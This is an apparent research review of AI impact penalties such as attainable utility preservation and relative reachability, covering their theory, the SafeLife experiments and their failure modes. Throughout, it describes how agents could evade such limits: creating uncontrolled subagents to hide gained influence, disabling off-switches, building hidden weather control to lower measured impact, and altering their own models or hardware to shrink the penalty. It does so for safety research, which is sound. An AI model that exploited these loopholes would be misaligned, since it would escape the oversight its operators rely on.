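Alexander Turner, lead author of *Conservative Agency*, develops this idea in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*. He calls a catastrophe objective if it destroys many agents' ability to get what they want, whatever their goals are. An asteroid strike is an example. Other catastrophes depend on an agent's particular values. If an agent values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, the first tied shoe is a catastrophe for that agent but not for others. Turner thinks that most human catastrophes are objective. The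 things people value are spread over many places and times, so a loss in one place rarely spoils the rest, and people who still have energy, resources and time can build something good again.

Turner conjectures that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". A goal is aligned, in this sense, if all its optimal policies do what people want. He bases the conjecture on the claims that people's long-term prospects remain reasonably good as long as they keep control of the future, and that a realistic agent would take that control away only to gain power for its own goal.

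If the conjecture holds, a penalty on gains in the agent's own power would remove its usual reason to cause a catastrophe. An agent rewarded for making paperclips could still improve its machines, but it would incur a large penalty for buying up the world's steel. Nobody would have to tell the agent what people value, because the penalty depends only on what the agent can do. This is the best argument that AUP could work as a general limit without a list of harms to avoid.

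### What the conjecture leaves out

Turner allows for exceptions. A goal of harming people would lead to catastrophe even if the AI didn't seek power, and an AI that mismanages a power grid could accidentally trigger a nuclear war. He also considers only a single capable AI, not what happens when many people deploy such agents.

One reader of *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* pointed out a gap in the wording. People teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but they wouldn't necessarily survive with oxygen. Similarly, an agent that can't gain power may still have some other catastrophic policy. Another reader worried that an agent that avoids only objective catastrophes could still have a reason to remove people from power, because that is terrible for people but leaves other agents' prospects intact. Turner replied that he didn't intend anyone to use "not an objective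 catastrophe" as a target.

The premise about power is under debate. Several mathematical theorems are meant to make precise the idea that AI agents are likely to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much these theorems bear on the risk of existential catastrophe.

A more basic problem for the storage agent's operator is that her premise covers every serious harm, while the conjecture covers only catastrophes that an agent causes because power is useful to it. Deleting the signing key gives the agent no power, and the agent deletes it only because it is indifferent to the key. The conjecture could therefore be entirely correct and the agent could still delete the key.

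The score also depends on whose abilities are measured. Turner imagines an event that traumatises people so badly that they can no longer get what they want, but leaves trout and AIs unaffected. He argues that this is still a general loss of ability, since the victims are also worse at building red cubes and at staying alive. But AUP uses the agent's attainable utilities, and the AI in this example is unaffected, so the score is zero. A loss of human ability raises the score only if the agent's attainable utilities depend on the people harmed.

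Some harms may not reduce anyone's later abilities. If an agent causes someone severe pain for an hour and the person recovers completely, the same goals are attainable afterwards as before. An attainable utility is a forecast of future reward, so it leaves out suffering that is already over. Turner doubts that people's values contain anything so delicate that a single past event could partly ruin the universe for them forever. A reader disagreed, citing how people regard the Holocaust, and suggested that past suffering may count so heavily that later good can hardly make up for it.

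### A small toxic stream and a large harmless one

A harm may leave the score unchanged, or it may raise the score less than a harmless change does.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Its reward is proportional to the production rate, and it can choose among reactions that the designers don't know in advance, each with different waste products. The penalty is the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that isn't running. Some waste, such as oxygen, is harmless, and some is toxic.

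Suppose a tonne of product earns one point. Reaction A releases 1 kilogram of toxic waste per tonne, and reaction B releases 50 kilograms of harmless oxygen. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per kilogram released, a tonne is worth $1 - \lambda$ with reaction A and $1 - 50\lambda$ with reaction B. The agent therefore prefers A to B at every positive $\lambda$, and above $\lambda = 1$ it shuts the plant down. Without the penalty, it would be indifferent between the two reactions.

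Relative reachability and AUP don't measure mass, but that doesn't automatically solve the problem. The agent can't collect either gas once it has dispersed, so a measure of what the agent can undo may treat the two alike. AUP would distinguish them if one of its auxiliary goals were to keep the fish in the river alive, but someone would have to think of including that goal. Lindner and colleagues make the general point that auxiliary goals can express which side effects are bad, but choosing goals that do so across all possible states is as error-prone as writing the reward function.

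### Orbits, cups and people

Physical size is an even worse guide to harm in the example of the planetary orbits. All living people together have a mass of roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's. If impact is mass multiplied by the distance it moves, shifting the Earth by a thousandth of a millimetre counts as much as carrying every person 15,000 kilometres. A penalty on this quantity could favour killing people if that helped the agent keep the orbits in balance.

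Tracking only large objects such as animals, mountains and planets, and ignoring atoms, doesn't solve the problem. Naiff and Goel show this with the orbit example, where the object affected is a planet. Attainable utility handles this case better because, with any ordinary discount factor, an orbital shift a billion years away has practically no effect on what the agent can achieve. But the same discounting also hides delayed harm that people do care about, such as a deletion that takes effect after thirty days.

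Relative reachability with equal weights on all states also has a problem, because it can score a person's death the same as a broken cup. Suppose a state records only whether a person is alive and whether a cup is intact. Either the death or the breakage makes two of the four states unreachable, so both score 0.5.

More detail can make the result worse. Suppose the state also records which of five rooms the person is in, if alive, and which of twenty places the cup is in, if intact. The person and the cup then have 6 and 21 possible conditions, which makes $6 \times 21 = 126$ states. Assume that the agent can move the cup and can ask the person to change rooms. With undiscounted reachability,

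$$d_{RR}(\text{death}) = \frac{5 \times 21}{126} \approx 0.83 \qquad\quad d_{RR}(\text{broken cup}) = \frac{6 \times 20}{126} \approx 0.95$$

The cup scores higher because the program distinguishes more places where it can be.

With a maximum reward of 1, a job that unavoidably breaks the cup is worth doing only if $\lambda$ is below about 1.05. A plan that earns the same reward but kills the person is worth doing up to $\lambda = 1.2$. The ceiling therefore fails, because every $\lambda$ that allows the first plan also allows the second. Heavily weighting the states in which the person is alive would fix this, but the designer would again be specifying something that must stay the same.

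### A bucket by a pool

In these examples, the harmful change differs physically from the harmless one. *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a case without that difference. A robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The fastest route is to run straight through and kick the bucket into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool.

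Whether the robot can reverse this depends on what counts as the same bucket of water. If only the quantity matters, it can refill the bucket from the pool. Restoring the balance of salts takes a lot of work, and restoring the same molecules is impossible. The bucket might hold ordinary water, water carefully mixed for an industrial process, or water from the last bath somebody's husband took before he died.

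For AUP, the earlier theorem on reversible steps limits how much the attainable utility of any goal can change, given the number of steps needed to undo the action. Suppose refilling the bucket takes 2 steps and remixing the salts takes 100. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can lose at most 100 units of attainable utility.

| What the program records about the water | Steps to restore it | Largest possible change in attainable utility |
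|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 2 | 2 |
| Quantity and salts | 100 | 63 |
| Every molecule | impossible | 100 |

If the program records only the water's quantity and salts, and the husband's bathwater has the same salts as the pool, kicking it over scores no higher than kicking over ordinary water. Recording every molecule can give that act a high score, but it can also give a high score to pouring a cup of tea.

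Turner replied to Armstrong that an AUP agent would walk around the bucket, since kicking it over would disturb most attainable utilities. Armstrong answered that this works only when a detour is available. Almost any action would do huge and permanent damage to some possible goal, so an agent that avoided all such damage would never do anything. The robot has to kick the bucket in some cases, and only human preferences determine which ones.

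Another commenter defended AUP by arguing that its penalty would roughly match the cost of replacing the contents. An expensive industrial mixture would then score higher than tap water without anyone describing human preferences. This defense works well for the industrial bucket, and it probably covers many harms in a company, where the harm is often the replacement cost itself. It doesn't work for the bathwater, because its value to the widow doesn't depend on the cost of making more.

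### Side effects worth having

An impact measure that doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues extend their chemical plant example so that the agent, while doing its job, finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. It should do so, but an impact penalty would encourage it not to.

AUP's absolute difference makes this worse, because it also penalises the agent for every goal that cleaner air makes easier. Counting only losses would remove that extra penalty, but it would also remove the penalty for gaining power, which the argument from the catastrophic convergence conjecture depends on.

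If an operator only wants to limit what an agent does, the agent doesn't violate that limit by failing to provide a benefit, though the missed benefit is still a drawback. She may accept an agent that leaves carbon dioxide alone if it also leaves everything else alone. The drawback is more serious when the agent could prevent someone else's accident, because a penalty on all change also discourages the rescue.

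Lindner and colleagues suggest that when an action scores high, the agent should ask its designer for feedback instead of receiving an automatic penalty. The designer could then approve the carbon capture and reject the toxic waste. The agent would ask only about unusual steps, but a harm that doesn't raise the score wouldn't prompt a question either.

Naiff and Goel propose treating impact and value separately. An agent would avoid actions with a high impact and a low or uncertain value, much as an investor avoids a risky asset with a poor expected return. Their example is restraining someone who a model predicts will commit a crime. The action may be slightly good on balance, but its value is debatable and its impact is high, so the agent should refrain. Capturing carbon could pass the same test if the agent's estimate of its value is reliable, but impact measures are meant for cases where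 that estimate may be wrong.

### Safe, useful and free of human values

Because of difficulties like these, Rohin Shah and Krakovna doubt that a measure can be safe, useful and free of human values all at once. A measure without information about values gives a physical event the same score whatever people think of it. But for almost any event, one can imagine people who would consider it a disaster. Some might think, for example, that all value is lost once an AI beats a human at Go. To protect every such group, the measure must give even the most harmless action a score of at least $\kappa$. The unavoidable impact of useful work, $m$, is then at least $\kappa$ too, so the agent can do nothing useful. If the measure scores some actions below $\kappa$, it doesn't protect the people who would regard those actions as disasters.

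Turner answers that real people don't have such values. He may well be right about the largest catastrophes, because a takeover or an asteroid strike would ruin almost any plan. But the measure's safety then depends on a general fact about human values, even if nobody has to list those values. That fact also seems less reliable for smaller harms. Somebody might treasure a bucket of bathwater, and one company's signing key is worthless to almost everyone outside it.

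The same point applies on a larger scale to an example from AXRP's host, Daniel Filan. He compared a butterfly whose wingbeat changes the weather everywhere a year later with someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city. Both make the world's weather different from what it would have been. A measure could separate them by whether the agent can foresee the result, but an agent with good enough forecasts would foresee both, and the remaining difference is that people care about the city.

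Krakovna doesn't think this makes impact measures useless. She said on AXRP that human preferences can enter through the choice of what a state records, the weights on different options, or both. She was unsure whether this would be any easier than teaching an AI human values in general. But she saw an advantage in giving low impact its own part of the reward, because designers could inspect that part more easily than a single learned reward for everything.

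### Learning what people find momentous

Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on what people care about, but they give several reasons to think an AI can learn impact more easily than value.

People agree more about an event's impact than about its value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland momentous, but disagreed about whether it was good. An AI that has to respect many people's views could therefore find more agreement on impact than on value.

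Overestimating an action's impact is also a safe mistake, because the AI loses some usefulness but causes no harm. Precision matters mainly for actions below the highest impact that the designers allow. Once an action is clearly above that limit, it makes little difference whether its score is twice the limit or five times.

Finally, the AI can use features that people don't value in themselves. The moon's disappearance would have enormous effects on things people do value, so whether the moon is still there is a useful indicator even for someone who doesn't care about the moon.

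To combine different people's views, Naiff and Goel suggest taking the highest score that anyone gives. For two people, A and B,

$$d_{A,B} = \max(d_A, d_B)$$

This would protect the husband's bathwater as long as the AI has learned how the widow would score its loss. But the maximum also raises the scores of ordinary actions. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of finding a given harmless action momentous. With ten people, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them does. With a thousand, it is practically 100%, and the agent can hardly do anything. For this rule to work in a large group, people would have to agree very strongly about impact, and on some questions they don't, such as whether killing a mouse matters much.

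Naiff and Goel imagine that, in practice, people would rate the outcomes of actions and designers would train a separate classifier on the ratings. They warn that an agent might learn to exploit the classifier's errors. That risk also weakens the argument about precision. The dangerous errors are those where the classifier scores a momentous action as minor, and an agent that looks for ways to do its task with a low impact score will tend to find them.

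Impact learning replaces the list of protected things with a sample of human judgements. The sample can cover far more than a designer could write down, and the classifier may extend it to similar cases. But a measure learned this way cannot be said to work without information about what people care about. It would help protect the signing key if the raters had seen the loss of something similar. A cautious classifier could also save the key by treating every unfamiliar kind of file as important, but a folder that nobody has opened for three years probably contains many such files, so the agent might be unable to free the space.

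### Clues in the way things are

Another approach infers people's preferences from their surroundings. According to Lindner and colleagues, Shah and colleagues developed a method in 2019 for learning which parts of an environment a person cares about, based on the assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. In Turner's example, if you wake up and see vases everywhere, they are probably important to someone, and you shouldn't break them. In the discussion of Armstrong's bucket, Krakovna mentioned such inference as a way to set the weights in an impact measure without asking people.

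This approach comes closest to fulfilling the promise of measuring impact without a list of harms. Nobody has to name the vases or rate their loss, because the state of the room is evidence of what people value. Amodei and colleagues had used the same assumption, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit their preferences, to argue that disturbances usually do more harm than good. Here it also helps to determine which disturbances matter.

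The drawback is that the agent has to interpret the evidence correctly. An intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over. A file that has been on a server for three years might be there because someone is protecting it or because nobody bothered to delete it, so its age doesn't distinguish the signing key from the blurred holiday snapshot. The agent might do better if it noticed that only two employees had permission to open the key, but it would need to know enough about how companies work to see why that matters.

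Some of the most valuable things may also show few signs that people have looked after them. People don't have to do anything to keep the planet in its orbit, and until recently they did little to preserve the climate. Conversely, a polluted river may have stayed polluted because nobody could afford to clean it up. An agent that inferred from this that people wanted the river polluted would preserve the pollution.

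Turner suggests an alternative that doesn't require modeling people. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, he notes that when people set a table for dinner, they make some goals easier to achieve and others harder. An agent could watch which of its own attainable utilities rise as people act, and infer what they are working towards. He expects a naive version to fail because many meaningless goals would fit the same observations.

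## Computing the measures in large and open environments

The ceiling $B/\lambda$ applies to the score that the agent calculates, so errors in the calculation loosen the limit on real impact. Suppose the calculated score is always at least a fraction $c$ of the true one. The agent keeps the calculated total at or below $B/\lambda$, so the true total can be as high as $B/(c\lambda)$, and the limit on serious harm becomes

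$$P(\text{serious harm}) \;\le\; \frac{B}{c\,\lambda\,\kappa}$$

With $B = 1$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 10$, an exact score gives the earlier limit of 20%. The limit rises to 40% if the agent may miss half of its impact. If it may miss nine tenths, the limit is 200% and no longer rules anything out.

As with the classifier trained on human ratings, the agent will tend to find plans whose impact the score underestimates. The entry *low impact* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, adds that a more capable AI has more plans to choose from, and so more chances to find one that the measure wrongly scores as harmless.

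### Forty yes-or-no facts

To compute relative reachability exactly, Krakovna and colleagues calculated how easily the agent could get from every state to every other. They write that the exact measure is not tractable in anything more complex than a gridworld. A world described by 40 yes-or-no facts has $2^{40}$ states, or about $10^{12}$, and about $10^{24}$ pairs of states. At one byte per pair, a table of these values would fill a trillion one-terabyte disks. The storage agent has 640 files, each either present or deleted, which gives more than $10^{192}$ states.

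Their program filled in the table from experience. It began by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and after each move it updated all the pairs that the move connected. A state the agent has never seen therefore counts as unreachable even from the baseline, so losing it adds nothing to the score. This matters little in a small room, where the agent has seen practically everything after thousands of episodes, but it is a problem in a large world. The storage agent would never have tried to publish a software update, so its score would not change if publishing one became impossible.

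Since relative reachability is an average, the agent could estimate it from a random sample of states. With $n$ sampled states, the standard error is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 0.01 for 2,500 states, regardless of the total number of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using representative states, and their 2020 paper on future tasks went in this direction. They drew possible tasks at random and trained one neural network, which takes a state and a goal as input, to estimate the values for all goals. They tested it only in gridworlds. Sampling also doesn't solve the harder problem of working out whether the agent could reach each sampled state.

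AUP takes much less computation than relative reachability. It needs one Q-function for each auxiliary goal, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn. Each Q-function estimates the value of the no-op as well as the action, so the one-step comparison needs no simulator.

A learned Q-function contains errors, and AUP's absolute value turns them into a penalty for acting. Suppose the estimates for an action and for the no-op have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. An action that changes nothing then gets an average penalty of about $1.13\sigma$ per goal. Averaging over more goals doesn't remove this penalty, because AUP takes the absolute value before averaging. AUP compares the no-op's estimate with itself, so the no-op's penalty is zero however large the error is.

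Dividing by SCALE can magnify the errors, because SCALE is close to zero when the agent could achieve almost nothing after a no-op. At a SCALE of 0.1, an error of 0.05 in PENALTY changes the score by 0.5. *low impact* describes a proposed penalty with a denominator of this kind, which alarmed the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky when he saw it on a whiteboard. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

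### AUP in SafeLife

The main test of AUP beyond gridworlds with a few dozen states is Turner and colleagues' 2020 experiment in SafeLife, where levels have billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and all other cells stay the same. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy a living cell next to it. Cells around the agent freeze, so the agent can ruin a moving pattern by walking up to it.

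The agent earned reward for creating grey cells on marked tiles in three of the four tasks, and for removing red cells in the fourth. Green patterns had no effect on the reward. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of a run with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern adds roughly 4.

The random goals from the gridworlds, with a separate reward for each state, would have taken far too much experience to learn here. Turner and colleagues instead used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it from the compressed version. Theirs compressed each view of the game to a single number, and that number served as the only auxiliary reward. Nobody chose what it should represent. Training had three stages:

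1. For 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random and collected images for training the autoencoder.
2. For 1 million steps, a network learned the Q-function of the auxiliary goal.
3. For 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task with the AUP penalty. The Q-function stayed fixed, while $\lambda$ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

Increasing the penalty weight gradually gave the agent time to learn the task. If the weight had been high from the start, the agent would have avoided the penalty by doing nothing.

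Turner and colleagues compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty: one used the same learning algorithm, PPO, and the other used a different standard algorithm, DQN. The third used AUP with a random projection of the image in place of the autoencoder. The fourth was penalised for every cell that differed from the start of the level. For each task, the researchers trained the agents on sets of eight randomly generated levels, generally four sets with five runs each, and scored them on those same levels. The percentages in the table are relative to the unpenalised PPO agent.

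| Task | AUP, reward | AUP, side effects | Plain penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | higher | 27.8% | also few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create cells near random spawners | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

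The plain penalty did better than AUP on side effects in two tasks. In levels without spawners, the agent causes nearly all change, so counting changed cells nearly measures the side-effect score. Spawners keep producing yellow cells at random, so the count also includes changes the agent didn't cause, and the agent with the plain penalty wandered erratically. AUP's result in the last task, which has spawners, is therefore the most impressive. Even the random projection cut side effects by 48% there, though it did little in the other tasks.

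Oddly, the penalty raised the reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide the agent's learning, and they accept that a penalty may always reduce the reward somewhat once an agent behaves optimally.

They then varied the settings on the first task. The agent did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, although about five had been needed in the Options gridworld. This surprised them, and they did not explain it. Using more numbers to represent the compressed image also usually made side effects worse, presumably because the resulting goals were harder to learn and the Q-functions less accurate. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. With the default settings, side effects were now just over half of the unpenalised agent's, compared with 27.8% in the main experiment on the same task. The results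 seem to depend a good deal on which levels the generator produces.

AUP took 8 GPU-hours per run, compared with 6 for the unpenalised agent, so the extra computation does not prevent its use at this scale.

However, the penalty was very weak as a limit on the agent. If the auxiliary reward ran from 0 to 1 per step, losing all of it would change the attainable utility by about 33 with the discount factor of 0.97. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty would be 3.3 points, only slightly more than the 3 points that the game awards for a single new cell on a marked tile, according to *SafeLife 1.0*. The experiment also did not check how close the learned Q-function was to the true one, so it gives no value for $c$. It does show that a rough score can help an agent avoid much of the damage, although between a quarter and three quarters of the side effects remained.

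### After SafeLife

Few tests at this scale have followed. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints the SafeLife study as its evidence that AUP scales. In other work that year, on agents that learn their objective late, Turner and colleagues returned to gridworlds, using 20 random goals and 20-step episodes. Griffin and colleagues describe their distance-impact penalty as scalable, but they too tested it in gridworlds.

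Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) used SafeLife in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*. They trained one agent only to avoid side effects, then penalised a second agent for choosing its actions with different probabilities from the first. The first agent could also guide others on tasks it had never trained on, and the results matched or came close to those from penalising side effects directly. However, the first agent had learned from SafeLife's own side-effect signal, and an operator has no such signal for harms she hasn't thought of. Miret and colleagues also report that agents with few side effects often did badly at their tasks because they hardly did anything.

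Other researchers have trained networks on the simpler question of whether the agent can undo a step. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a classifier learns to recognise irreversible states in simulated robot tasks, such as a mug out of reach or a runner lying on its back. It needs labels for some states, which the agent requests as it goes. Like the unreachability penalty, a yes-or-no classifier can't distinguish one broken vase from a hundred. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises an earlier estimator for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead, which misses longer ways back. With a short window, it would treat the company's archive in slow storage as permanently lost. The paper replaces the estimator with a running estimate whose horizon designers can adjust, and adds a mechanism for rolling back bad moves.

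Theoretical work has also stayed with small models. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), which cites AUP, addresses how to protect a supervisor's ability to intervene in groups of agents. It proposes starting from models small enough to list every dependency.

### What the agent doesn't see

The SafeLife agent saw a window of 25 by 25 cells around itself, which covers nearly all of the game's 26 by 26 benchmark boards. Turner and colleagues note that nobody had evaluated AUP where the agent sees only part of the state, and that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values.

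Naiff and Goel describe the more realistic case, in which the agent knows neither the state nor the true rules of the environment. It has a history of observations and an imperfect model that predicts the next observation from that history and an action. It has to infer both the baseline and the impact from this model.

Suppose the storage agent sees only one copy of the signing key but thinks there is a 95% chance that somebody keeps another in a safe. If losing the key for good scores 0.5, the expected score for deleting it is $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. At $\lambda = 10$ the penalty is 0.25, so a plan with a reward of 1 is still worth carrying out. If its estimate is sound, the agent destroys something irreplaceable in about one such case in twenty. If this company never keeps second copies, $c$ is 0.05 and the formula no longer limits anything.

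Some errors in the model don't change the measured impact, because the agent uses the same model to predict what happens with and without its action. If it overestimates how many files the staff will upload tomorrow, it does so in both predictions, and the error cancels out. But if the model contains no link between the key and the software updates, the updates work in both predictions and the agent finds no impact on them.

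### Every step changes the weather

A good model causes a different problem, because many environments are chaotic and tiny differences in them grow into large ones. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which may alter the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. Lindner and colleagues point out that this affects capable agents most, since an agent with a powerful physics engine finds large consequences in everything it does. Making the agent worse at prediction would not solve this, because it needs the same skill to foresee real side effects.

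Suppose every action has an impact score of 1, because it changes the world's weather completely, and only the no-op scores 0. The agent can choose a careful plan with a reward of 0.8 or a reckless one with a reward of 1. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent does nothing. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent takes the reckless plan, as it would without any penalty, because both plans receive the same penalty. No weight leads it to the careful plan. *Low impact* calls the second outcome "chaotic permissiveness". If any movement rearranges the whole atmosphere anyway, the AI might as well rearrange it to its liking.

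The problem is most severe for penalties that compare states directly. *SafeLife 1.0* notes that reachability is difficult to use in random environments because nearly every state the agent visits is unique. With discounting, the chance of reaching one exact arrangement of cells soon enough to count is close to zero from any state, so the loss measured by relative reachability may also be close to zero. AUP's Q-functions, by contrast, average over random outcomes. If the spawners are equally likely to produce a pattern after an action and after a no-op, their effects cancel in the comparison, which may be why AUP could handle them.

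Impact penalties also encourage agents to interfere with unpredictable surroundings. In *SafeLife 1.0*, agents penalized for changed cells preferred to destroy the spawners rather than let them make new patterns. *low impact* gives a larger hypothetical example, in which an AI has to paint cars pink and uses the job to set up a hidden system for controlling the weather. Its later jobs then disturb the weather less and have a lower measured impact.

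### Coarser descriptions

One remedy is to describe the world in less detail. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop should use broad totals rather than model each customer. Walking across a room eventually changes the position of every air molecule, but not how full the company's storage is.

Lindner and colleagues see two weaknesses in coarse descriptions. Chaos also affects coarse facts, such as whether it rains in a certain city on a certain day. And an advanced AI may do better by choosing its own description of the world, and then the designers no longer control how coarse it is. The operator faces a third difficulty, because a description coarse enough to ignore trivial changes may also ignore the signing key. If the agent records only how full each folder is, the key appears in that record only as a few kilobytes of used space.

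### Comparing probabilities

The other remedy is to compare the probabilities of outcomes rather than single histories. Lindner and colleagues take this approach from Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty. They define $p(s_t \mid A)$ as the probability of a state given the agent's actions and $p(s_t \mid B)$ as its probability given the baseline actions. Both probabilities average over everything the agent doesn't control. Lindner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no impact penalty they knew of for learning agents compared probabilities in this way.

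Suppose an agent prints a document in a city where it rains on 30% of days. A few weeks later, the weather in the world with the printout is independent of the weather in the world without it. Rain then differs between the two histories on $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of days, or about 150 days a year, and a penalty that compares single histories includes all of them. A penalty that compares probabilities is zero, because the probability of rain is 30% in both worlds. If the agent seeds the clouds and raises the chance of rain on a given day to 45%, this second penalty includes the difference of 0.15.

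For the weather, the remedy works well even for very capable agents, because even a superhuman forecaster would not know on which days the printout causes rain. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that chaos makes weather forecasts impossible beyond about ten days for any intelligence, even though people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds. To trace the effect of a printout, the agent would have to know the state of the air with an error smaller than the tiny disturbance that the printer makes.

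It works less well for effects that are trivial but predictable. For example, if the agent answers an email, it may foresee that the recipient will move a meeting from three o'clock to four. The probability of a meeting at three then drops from 90% to 5%, which raises the penalty even though nobody minds the change.

*SafeLife 1.0* shows how much computation comparing probabilities takes in practice. To score side effects, it samples 1,000 states after the end of the run, both with and without the agent's actions, and compares how often each cell is alive. In levels with spawners, two samples in which the agent did nothing differ by about 10% of the usual number of random cells. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states. The sampling requires a full simulation of the level, so the game uses the score for testing and not for training.

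The designer also has to choose how to measure the gap between two sets of probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula takes the largest gap for any single combination of facts. Suppose there are 100 independent facts, each as uncertain as a coin toss, and the AI fixes the outcome of 50 of them. Every combination still has a probability of at most $2^{-50}$, so the largest gap is below $10^{-15}$. The formula would give a large value only if the AI made one particular combination likely.

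Adding up the gaps over all combinations avoids this, but the sum is too sensitive when the list is long. If an action raises the probability of each of a billion such facts from 50% to 50.003%, the total shift in probability is about two thirds of the maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein's undetectability handles both cases better. It measures how large a random sample of the facts an observer would need to tell whether the AI was on. The observer would need only a handful in the first case, but more than half of the billion in the second. However, the AI has to estimate what an ideal observer would conclude.

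*Low impact* raises a different objection, that an AI might release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Suppose a leak gives each of a million people a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling ill. If the penalty is computed for each person separately, each change is only 0.0001. If the description includes the number of poisonings in the city, the expected number rises from 0 to 100 and the penalty is large. Comparing probabilities detects harm to unknown victims only if somebody has included the right totals in the description.

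### When the model changes

Good behaviour in training does not show that an impact penalty will keep working, because the penalty relies on the agent's description of the world, which may change as the agent learns. *low impact* considers a penalty on the number of things an action affects. During training, the AI's model contains few causal links, and careful plans receive lower penalties than careless ones. Later the AI learns physics in which every action slightly affects every particle it can ever reach. Every plan then receives the same maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences the AI's choices. A penalty on the movement of atoms could fail in the opposite way, by falling to zero once the AI describes the world in quarks and no longer has a variable for atoms.

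Naiff and Goel compare this to a person who loses their faith and no longer considers private blasphemy a grave act. They worry that as an AI's model improves, its idea of impact will diverge from the human one.

Smaller refinements can have the same effect. Suppose the storage agent at first treats files with different names as different items. It then learns to compare their contents, so deleting a duplicate correctly scores zero. Later it learns that it can produce a nearly identical picture from a thumbnail, and it begins to count family photos as recoverable. Each step makes the model more accurate about what the agent can do, but after the last one, the model no longer matches what the family means by a photo. Greater detail can also reorder the scores, as it did with the person and the cup.

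A measure that worked in every possible model would solve this. For the sake of argument, *low impact* supposes a general notion of distance between outcomes that gives sensible answers whether the AI models the world in terms of atoms, quantum fields or chess moves, and comments that this is already far from trivial. Naiff and Goel suggest training their impact classifier only after the AI has learned how the world works, so that the training doesn't alter the AI's model. That postpones the problem until the AI learns something new. Freezing the description used for the score would keep the score's meaning stable, but the score would miss any harm that only the newer model can represent.

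The AI may also change its model to lower the penalty. It computes its impact from its own beliefs, so the penalty falls if it comes to believe that its actions matter less. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against defining the AI's probabilities as whatever a particular piece of hardware outputs, because the AI could alter the hardware. They add that even a change in how the AI processes its inputs might alter the penalty. Naiff and Goel think an AI has an even stronger incentive to tamper in this way than to tamper with a reward signal, because escaping the penalty also frees it to pursue its goals in the real world. In 2023 they knew of hardly any low-impact research on either tampering or changing models.

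## Influence held outside the agent and measures of people's options

The last untested premise behind the ceiling $B/\lambda$ is that the agent can't gain influence that the score misses. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both measure only what the agent itself could still do, so the premise fails if influence can be held outside the agent.

### Looking inwards

Alexander Turner sees this inward view as a strength. On his website, TurnTrout, he describes an agent that tracks its own abilities instead of its physical effects on the world. Rearranging stars that nobody can reach would be an enormous physical change, but it would not change anyone's abilities, so the agent can ignore it. Turner adds that a gap remains between this concept and any formula for it.

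The two formulas share a limitation. Both $V_r(s)$ and $R(x;y)$ take a maximum over policies $\pi$, and $\pi$ is always the agent's own policy. They account for what people and other machines do only through the transition probabilities $p(z \mid s,a)$, as part of the agent's environment.

Suppose an agent's task is to make paperclips, and it has an auxiliary goal of making red cubes. Something the agent does leads to a factory that makes ten thousand paperclips a day but takes no orders from the agent. The agent can't make any more red cubes than before, so its attainable utility for that goal hasn't changed and it receives no penalty, even though it has gained a great deal of influence over the world.

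### Losses still count, gains can hide

Stuart Armstrong worked through this problem in *Subagents and impact measures* (2020). A subagent is a second system that an agent creates to act in its place. As Naiff and Goel summarise the result, a rule against losing ability still works when the agent can create subagents, but a rule against gaining ability may not. The loophole exists only if the agent doesn't control the subagent once it starts to act, because the subagent's actions would otherwise be part of what the agent can do. Creating the subagent must also not raise the score, which only loosely limits what kind of subagent it can be. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could also persuade a person to act for it.

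Losses are harder to hide. If the storage agent gets another program to delete the signing key, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the key exists, just as if it had deleted the key itself. But if the other program would restore the key on request, the agent has kept the option.

This is a problem for AUP, because the argument from the catastrophic convergence conjecture depends on AUP's penalty for gains. The penalty for losses is unaffected, but relative reachability already penalizes losses, and in the off-switch experiments that penalty often failed to stop the agent from disabling the switch.

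### An agent that can put everything back

Power also undermines the rule against losses. Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful agent has so many actions available that it can change a great deal and still keep its ability to achieve its goals.

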